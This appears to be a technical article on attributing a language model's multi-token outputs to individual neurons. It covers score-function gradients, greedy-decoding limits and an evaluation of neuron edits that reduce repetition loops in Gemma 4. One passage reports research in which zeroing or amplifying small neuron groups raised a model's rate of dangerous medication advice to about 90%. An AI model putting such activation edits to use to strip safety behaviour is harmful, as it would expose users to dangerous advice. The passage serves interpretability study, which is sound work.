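Many words have more than one token. Miglani and colleagues give the example of "spending", which some models split into "sp" and "ending". If "sp" has a probability of 5% and "ending" has a probability of 90% after "sp", the word has a probability of 4.5%. The natural score for the word is the sum of the scores for the two log-probabilities.

Using only the first piece, as in the caption study with GPT-J, takes fewer backward passes if we need a separate score for each token. It often captures most of the effect, because the second piece tends to be easy to predict. But "sp" could also begin "sports" or "spring", so a neuron that raises its probability may be promoting one of those words. We need the second piece to tell which neurons favoured "ending" over "orts". The model generates the second piece in a new forward pass, so neurons at the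 position of "sp" can contribute to it even though they had no influence on "sp".

When words have different numbers of tokens, summing the tokens' log-probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole token sequence, but averaging them doesn't. The sum isn't exactly the log-probability of the word if the same tokens could also begin a longer word. For example, if "spend" is a single token, its probability includes cases where the next token is "ing".

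The length of the answer causes a similar difficulty. A neuron that adds 0.02 to the log-probability of each of 200 tokens has a summed score of 4, more than a neuron that adds 3 to the log-probability of a single name. Dividing by the number of tokens makes answers of different lengths easier to compare but doesn't change the order of these two neurons. It also dilutes brief effects, since the neuron that added 3 would average 0.3 over a ten-token answer but 0.015 over the 200-token one. Taking each neuron's largest score on any token avoids this dilution, but a longer answer gives every neuron more chances to reach a high value.

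*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* ignores punctuation and formatting when it scores input tokens, to reduce noise. Doing the same when scoring neurons could discard important activations. In the example above, the model predicted "Paris" at the position of the comma. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) scored internal vectors against a loss over complete answers that the researchers supplied, and several of the high scores were at words that mark whose turn it is to speak. Leaving punctuation out of only the target is safer, because the neurons at those positions can still receive scores for other tokens.

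### How far a neuron is from the token it affects

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the most important neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are at the position where the model chooses a token. If they always were, a researcher could ignore neurons at earlier positions. The ADAG system selects neurons with RelP, groups those with similar roles, and uses language models to describe each group.

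They took the first 128 tokens of 100 web documents and scored every MLP neuron for the logit of each actual next token. For each of these tokens, they found the neuron with the largest contribution in each layer and recorded how many tokens before the predicting position it was. They excluded the marker at the start of the text. In layer 0, the top neuron was at an earlier position more than half the time. In later layers, it was more often at the predicting position itself. In the last layer it has to be there, since no attention block follows.

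These results make it risky to score only the predicting position, at least in early layers. However, earlier positions also have many more activations in total. When the model predicts the token after position 100, layer 0 has 14,336 activations at that position and about 1.4 million before it. If position made no difference, the top neuron would be at an earlier position about 99% of the time, so even in layer 0, the top neuron is probably at the predicting position much more often than chance. RelP may also understate the influence of earlier neurons, because it ignores their effect on where a head attends.

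Arora and colleagues found a related pattern when they traced the strongest activations of 128 randomly chosen neurons in each layer back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of the effect only in the first three layers. The activation of a neuron in a late layer at a generated token can therefore depend heavily on a much earlier part of the prompt.

In some cases the first token of an answer is a sufficient target. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes led the model to give dangerous advice about pills, and about 150 variants of it. They used only the model's highest logits for the first token of the answer as the target. They scored neurons at every position in the prompt and divided the high-scoring ones into 20 groups. Then they changed one group at a time and generated 50 answers. The original model gave harmful advice in 28% of them. Setting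 one group of 13 neurons to zero raised this to 88%, but also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Doubling the activations of another group, with 23 neurons, raised the share of harmful answers to 90%. Scores for the first token alone therefore identified neurons that influenced the whole answer.

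## When changing a neuron changes the text that follows

A fixed-text score estimates how much a neuron contributed to tokens the model has already generated. If a researcher removes the neuron and lets the model write a new answer, one token may change, and every later forward pass then runs on different text.

Suppose a model always picks the most probable token (*greedy decoding*) and we ask it to name an Australian city and its state. The logit of "Sydney" is 0.1 higher than the logit of "Melbourne", and all other logits are much lower. One neuron adds 0.3 to the logit of "Sydney" and affects nothing else. Without this neuron, the logit of "Melbourne" is 0.2 higher than the logit of "Sydney", so the model writes "Melbourne" and then "Victoria" instead of "New South Wales".

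Removing the neuron while holding the text fixed lowers the probability of "Sydney" from 52.5% to 45.0%, and its log-probability by 0.15. The neuron determined which state the answer would name, but its score for "New South Wales" is zero because the fixed text contains "Sydney" with or without the neuron.

A neuron that supplied only 0.05 of the logit would have about a sixth of the first neuron's score for "Sydney". But removing it would not change the answer, since "Sydney" would still lead by 0.05.

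### Why greedy choice has no useful gradient

Say the neuron's activation is 3 and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the logit of "Sydney". If we set the activation to $v$, the lead of "Sydney" is $0.1v - 0.2$. Let the outcome be 1 if the answer names New South Wales and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome is 1 when $v$ is above 2 and 0 when $v$ is below 2, so its slope is zero everywhere except at 2, where the outcome jumps and the slope is undefined.

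Activation times gradient gives the neuron a score of zero, even though removing the neuron changes the outcome from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients doesn't help, because the gradient is zero at almost every point on the path.

One response is to replace the jump with a smooth curve. *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2017) did this to train translation models, so that the gradient is informative near the points where a choice would change. For example, we could replace the greedy choice with a weight of $\sigma(kd)$ on "Sydney", where $d$ is its lead and $k$ sets how sharp the choice is. With $k = 10$, removing the neuron lowers the weight by 0.61, and activation times gradient estimates 0.59. With $k = 100$, the weight falls by almost exactly 1, as in greedy decoding, but the estimate is 0.001. The gradient therefore becomes less informative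 as the curve approaches the real choice. With a soft choice, the next pass also reads a blend of two cities, which never happens in ordinary generation.

A simpler approach is to score the lead itself, a logit difference that changes smoothly. In the example, the neuron's score for the lead is 0.3 and the lead is 0.1, so we predict that removing the neuron will switch the token. A researcher can make this comparison at each token of a fixed text up to the first predicted switch. After that, the scores are for a text that the edited model would no longer generate.

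*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) proves a related guarantee for two runs of greedy decoding whose logits differ slightly. The texts stay identical as long as, at every step, the top token's logit exceeds the runner-up's by more than twice the largest change in any logit. The factor of two is needed because the top token's logit may fall while the runner-up's rises. The proof is by induction. If the texts match so far, both runs receive the same input, and the condition ensures that the next token is also the same.

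The top token often has only a small lead over the next one. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) ran the small model Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, generating up to 128 tokens per answer. They compared mathematically equivalent ways of running it, such as one prompt at a time or four together, which differ only in rounding. The rounding differences changed between 60% and 69% of 150 greedy answers. At all 296 places where two answers first differed, the top token led by at most 0.375. About 11% of all positions had a lead that small, or roughly 14 in a typical answer.

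So a neuron that shifts logits by a few tenths has many chances to change the text, and so does almost any other disturbance. A new answer after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the neuron had anything to do with the content. The researcher also needs to run the original and edited models in the same way. When Khan and Kumar R repeated a run exactly, all 60 answers were the same. Higher numerical precision also makes results more repeatable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the hardware and batch setup altered over 90% of a 7-billion-parameter model's greedy answers to maths problems in 16-bit BF16 precision, but only 2.2% in 32-bit precision.

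### The score-function gradient

Sampling removes the jump from the average outcome. A small change in a logit may not change any particular answer, but it slightly changes the probability of every answer, and so the average.

Let $R(y)$ be the outcome's value for a complete text $y$, such as 1 if the text falls into a repetition loop and 0 otherwise. At every position, replace the neuron's activation with $a'_u + m(a_u - a'_u)$, so that $m = 1$ is the ordinary model and $m = 0$ is ablation. The average outcome is

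$$J(m) = \sum_y P_m(y)\,R(y).$$

The value of a given text doesn't depend on $m$, only its probability does. Since the derivative of $\log P$ is the derivative of $P$ divided by $P$,

$$\frac{dJ}{dm} = \sum_y R(y)\,\frac{dP_m(y)}{dm} = \sum_y P_m(y)\,R(y)\,\frac{d\log P_m(y)}{dm}.$$

The last expression is an average over texts that the model itself generates. The log-probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so at $m = 1$ its derivative is the neuron's fixed-text score summed over positions and tokens. If we call this sum $S(y)$, the first-order estimate of the neuron's effect on the outcome is

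$$J(1) - J(0) \approx \text{average of } R(y)\,S(y).$$

This is the *score-function gradient*, also called REINFORCE or the likelihood-ratio method (*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, 2019). "Score" is a statistical term for the derivative of a log-probability. The outcome doesn't have to be differentiable or even continuous (*The Concrete Distribution*, 2016). It could be the pass-or-fail result of a program that checks a proof.

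To use it for neurons, a researcher does the following:

1. Sample many answers from the unaltered model and record the outcome of each.
2. Replay each answer in one pass and backpropagate from its total log-probability.
3. Compute every neuron's summed fixed-text score for each answer.
4. Multiply these scores by the answer's outcome and average over the answers.

### One branch, worked through

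Suppose the model now samples its answer to the question about Australia. Without the neuron, "Sydney" and "Melbourne" have equal logits, and the neuron adds 0.5 to the logit for "Sydney". This raises the probability of "Sydney" from 0.5 to 0.6225, so the neuron's true effect on how often the answer names New South Wales is 0.1225.

| Answer | Probability | Fixed-text score | Outcome | Outcome × score |
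|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, New South Wales | 0.6225 | 0.1888 | 1 | 0.1888 |
| Melbourne, Victoria | 0.3775 | −0.3112 | 0 | 0 |

Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives $0.6225 \times 0.1888 = 0.1175$, which is 4% below the true effect. The error comes from the curvature of the softmax, as it did for a single token.

The neuron gets credit for the state although it only influenced the city. If the outcome depended less strictly on the branch, the credit would shrink in proportion. For example, if answers that began with "Sydney" were correct 90% of the time and the others 20%, the neuron's effect on accuracy would be $0.7 \times 0.1225 \approx 0.086$.

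The fixed-text scores themselves average to zero, since $0.6225 \times 0.1888$ and $0.3775 \times 0.3112$ are equal. This holds for every neuron because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so a neuron that makes some texts more likely must make others less likely. A high fixed-text score on one answer therefore means the neuron made that answer more likely relative to the alternatives. Whether it made a kind of outcome more likely depends on the other answers too.

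### Sampling noise

Because the scores average to zero, we can subtract any constant from the outcomes without changing the expected result. Subtracting the average outcome usually reduces the noise. In the example with 100 sampled answers, it cuts the standard error from 0.009 to 0.006.

The effect is harder to estimate in longer answers. Suppose the answer contains 49 other choices that are just as close and just as influenced by the neuron, but unrelated to the state. Each adds a random amount to $S(y)$. Even with the average outcome subtracted, the standard error for 100 answers rises to 0.082, while the effect is 0.1175. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the effect would take about 4,900 answers. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) notes that the variance of this estimator often grows linearly with the number of sampled variables, which here are tokens.

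For a single neuron, it would be better to ablate it and generate new answers. With 100 answers from each version of the model, the standard error would be about 0.070, and the estimate would not rely on a first-order approximation. The score-function gradient has the advantage of providing estimates for every neuron from the same 100 answers.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to mathematical reasoning in *From Outcome to Representation*. Their method, Integrated Policy Gradient, averages score-function gradients over ten steps from a zero baseline to the actual activations, using groups of three or five sampled answers. The outcome is either the correctness of the final answer or a rating from a separate model. The units they call neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

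To check the method, the researchers ablated random groups of coordinates while the model generated answers, and recorded which groups reduced accuracy most. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method's top coordinates overlapped with the coordinates found by ablation by 30.5% on average, compared with 9.1% for ordinary Integrated Gradients and 6.4% for random choice. Using the outcome as the target clearly adds information that a fixed-text target lacks, although most of the top coordinates still didn't match. The benefit of averaging along a path is less certain. On 500 maths problems, amplifying the coordinates chosen with a single gradient raised accuracy from 63.0% to 64.6%. Amplifying those chosen with the path average raised it to 65.8%, which is six more problems solved than with the single gradient.

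### Reusing the same random numbers

When a researcher compares sampled answers with and without a neuron, some of the difference comes from the random draws. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) separate the effect of these draws from the effect of changing the model. A program can sample a token by adding a random number to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. If the numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, this reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. The researcher can then use the same random numbers for both versions of the model.

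In the example, suppose the random numbers are 0.4 for "Sydney" and 0.7 for "Melbourne". With the neuron, "Sydney" wins by 0.9 to 0.7, and without it "Melbourne" wins by 0.7 to 0.4. Over many draws, the neuron changes the city in 12.25% of cases, always in the same direction, so the standard error for 100 pairs of answers is 0.033, compared with 0.070 for independent draws. Sharing random numbers helps less once the texts differ, because the same numbers then apply to different choices.

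Ravfogel and colleagues can also infer random numbers that fit an existing text. But the result depends on which sampling procedure they assume, since two procedures can give identical probabilities but different answers about what a particular text would have become. When they applied common interventions to GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B, the texts often changed in unintended ways. For example, interventions on gender altered unrelated completions.

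### Repetition loops in Gemma 4

Lazaridis and colleagues tested whether fixed-text scores could be used to find neurons that change a whole answer. Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes start repeating themselves when they write a long list. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for almost every remaining entry. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) had attributed roughly 30% of repetition problems to neurons that could be switched off, and left the rest unexplained.

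They used eight prompts with eight random seeds each, with and without a "thinking" stage in which the model reasons before answering. This gave 128 answers per model, each up to 1,536 tokens. A program counted an answer as a loop if it ended in a short sequence repeated at least three times, or had four consecutive list entries with the same content. In a sample of 81 answers also judged by humans, 88% of the loops the program reported were real, and it found 82% of the real loops.

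They looked for candidate neurons using the summed scores for a loop token described earlier, with the sign reversed so that a positive score means removing the neuron should make the loop token more likely. They then edited the model's weights to remove, reverse or amplify the top candidates' output vectors, and generated complete answers with each edited model.

The edits they selected differ greatly in size. In E2B they reversed one neuron in layer 10 and amplified another in layer 12. They removed three neurons in E4B and 1,062 neurons, about 5% of one layer, in the 31-billion-parameter model. Each layer of the 26-billion-parameter model has 128 separate MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. In this model they switched off three experts, which they chose by how much more often the model used them inside a loop than before it, so this edit doesn't test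 the gradient score.

With the edits fixed, they generated answers to six other prompts with new seeds. Loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 answers. They also made five random edits per model, which applied the same operations to the same number of other units in the same layers:

| Model (96 answers each) | Loops in original model | With selected edit | Average with random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 6 | 1 | 4.6 |
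| E4B | 18 | 2 | 14.6 |
| 31B | 13 | 3 | 8.6 |
| 26B (experts) | 9 | 6 | 5.6 |

For the three models with edited neurons, loops fell from 37 to 6. This is good evidence that a score computed on a fixed text can help find neurons that influence a long answer, at least when researchers test the candidates on complete answers before choosing among them.

### Where the loop appears and where an edit prevents it

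Complete answers were necessary because the single-token measurements didn't identify the best places to edit. In one E2B loop, the model predicted "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", with a probability of 0.99997. Zeroing the MLP in layer 13 lowered this to 0.017. Zeroing the attention block in layer 14 or the MLP in layer 15 lowered it almost to zero, and zeroing components in other layers had little effect.

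Yet removing neurons that supported the loop token in a layer such as 15 was worse than doing nothing, because the model settled into a different pattern. Lazaridis and colleagues tried every layer from 8 to 20 and found that editing a few neurons reliably stopped the loops without harming other abilities only in layer 10. Testing on complete answers can therefore rule out neurons that affect the current word in a loop but don't affect whether the model loops.

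Zeroing the key neuron in layer 10 at the loop position changed the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.0001. Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that the neuron's effect at any one position is tiny and builds up over hundreds of tokens. That may be right, but the measurement is a poor guide to the size of the effect because the probability was so close to 1. A drop of 0.0001, from 0.99997 to 0.99987, would lower the corresponding logit difference by almost 1.5. If two tokens were equally likely, a change of that size would raise one of them to 81%. So the neuron could also have a large effect at a few uncertain tokens earlier in the answer.

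The choice of target may also explain part of the mismatch. A token inside a loop follows text that already repeats, so its score mainly reflects what keeps the loop going. The neurons that start the loop may act much earlier, when the model could still have written something else.

### New prompts and seeds

The single-neuron result shows why the researchers needed to test the edit on prompts and seeds they hadn't used to choose it. Reversing only the neuron in layer 10 removed all 13 of E2B's loops from the original 128 answers. On the 96 new answers, loops fell only from 6 to 4. The edit prevented five loops and caused three new ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. Answers that ended naturally fell from 90 to 81.

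Twelve of the original 13 loops came from the constellation prompt, so the first test had covered little more than one question. Lazaridis and colleagues had also compared many edits on those same answers, and the edit that scores best among many usually looks better than it is.

Testing on new prompts can rule out an edit that works only on the answers used to select it, but these six prompts were not very different from the old ones. Four were rewordings, and all 46 loops occurred on those four. The other two, which asked for the US states and the chemical elements, couldn't show any improvement because the original models never looped on them. When the researchers allowed for the small number of prompts, they estimated that looping fell by 8.9 percentage points across all models, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 18.0. The interval for each individual model included zero.

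### Random edits that worked as well

Random edits test whether any change of the same kind and size would have reduced looping. It might, because a small disturbance can make the model generate different text that avoids the loop. Across the four models, the random edits left about 33 loops on average, compared with 46 without edits. More than a third of the improvement may therefore have little to do with which units the researchers selected, though some of the drop from random edits could be chance.

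The selected edit beat all five random edits in four cases: E4B with and without thinking, E2B without thinking, and the 31-billion-parameter model with thinking. An edit no better than random would do this one time in six, so a single result is weak evidence by itself. The results for E4B are more convincing because the margin was large. Without thinking, the selected edit left no loops in 48 answers, while the random edits each left between 7 and 10.

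In the other settings, the selected edits did not stand out from the random ones. With thinking, the original E2B had no loops on the new answers, the selected edit caused one, and four of the five random edits did at least as well as the selected edit. For the model with experts, two of the five random edits did at least as well as the selected edit with thinking, and four did without thinking. The 31-billion-parameter model had no loops to remove without thinking.

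### Rankings that change from one loop to the next

The low correlations between rankings described earlier, which averaged 0.056 for E4B and 0.122 for the 31-billion-parameter model, came from pairs of loops on the same prompt. Between different prompts, the correlations were 0.007 and 0.138, so for the larger model, two answers to the same question gave rankings no more alike than answers to different questions. The strongest layer was also unstable. When Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer ablation on six loops per model, it never matched the layer they had edited.

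A correlation over a whole layer may exaggerate the disagreement, because it includes thousands of neurons with scores near zero, whose order is mostly noise. But the top 100 neurons also differed in most cases. So the three neurons removed from E4B are probably not the only ones that would have worked, and a different loop might have led to others.

The results also depended on how rankings were combined. The edit to the 31-billion-parameter model used 1,000 neurons from a ranking on a prompt about the television series *Firefly* and 100 from a ranking on a prompt about *The Wire*, with some overlap. It removed all 13 loops from the 64 original answers with thinking. Removing only neurons that ranked highly on both prompts left 9 to 11 loops. These sets of neurons were much smaller, which may account for some of the difference, but the model also tended to get stuck on different episode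 titles for the two prompts.

### What replaced the loops

An answer can avoid looping and still be bad. With its two-neuron edit, E2B covered 69.5% of the requested items in the new lists, down from 79.5%. E4B's coverage hardly changed.

The larger models developed another problem when they were allowed to write 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. On three difficult prompts, the edit to the 31-billion-parameter model reduced the number of answers that looped until the token limit from 26 to 12 out of 48. But the number in which the model kept correcting itself until the limit rose from 6 to 26, so the total number of unfinished answers rose from 32 to 38. The model often didn't know the episode titles it was trying to list, and removing neurons that sustained the repetition couldn't add that knowledge.
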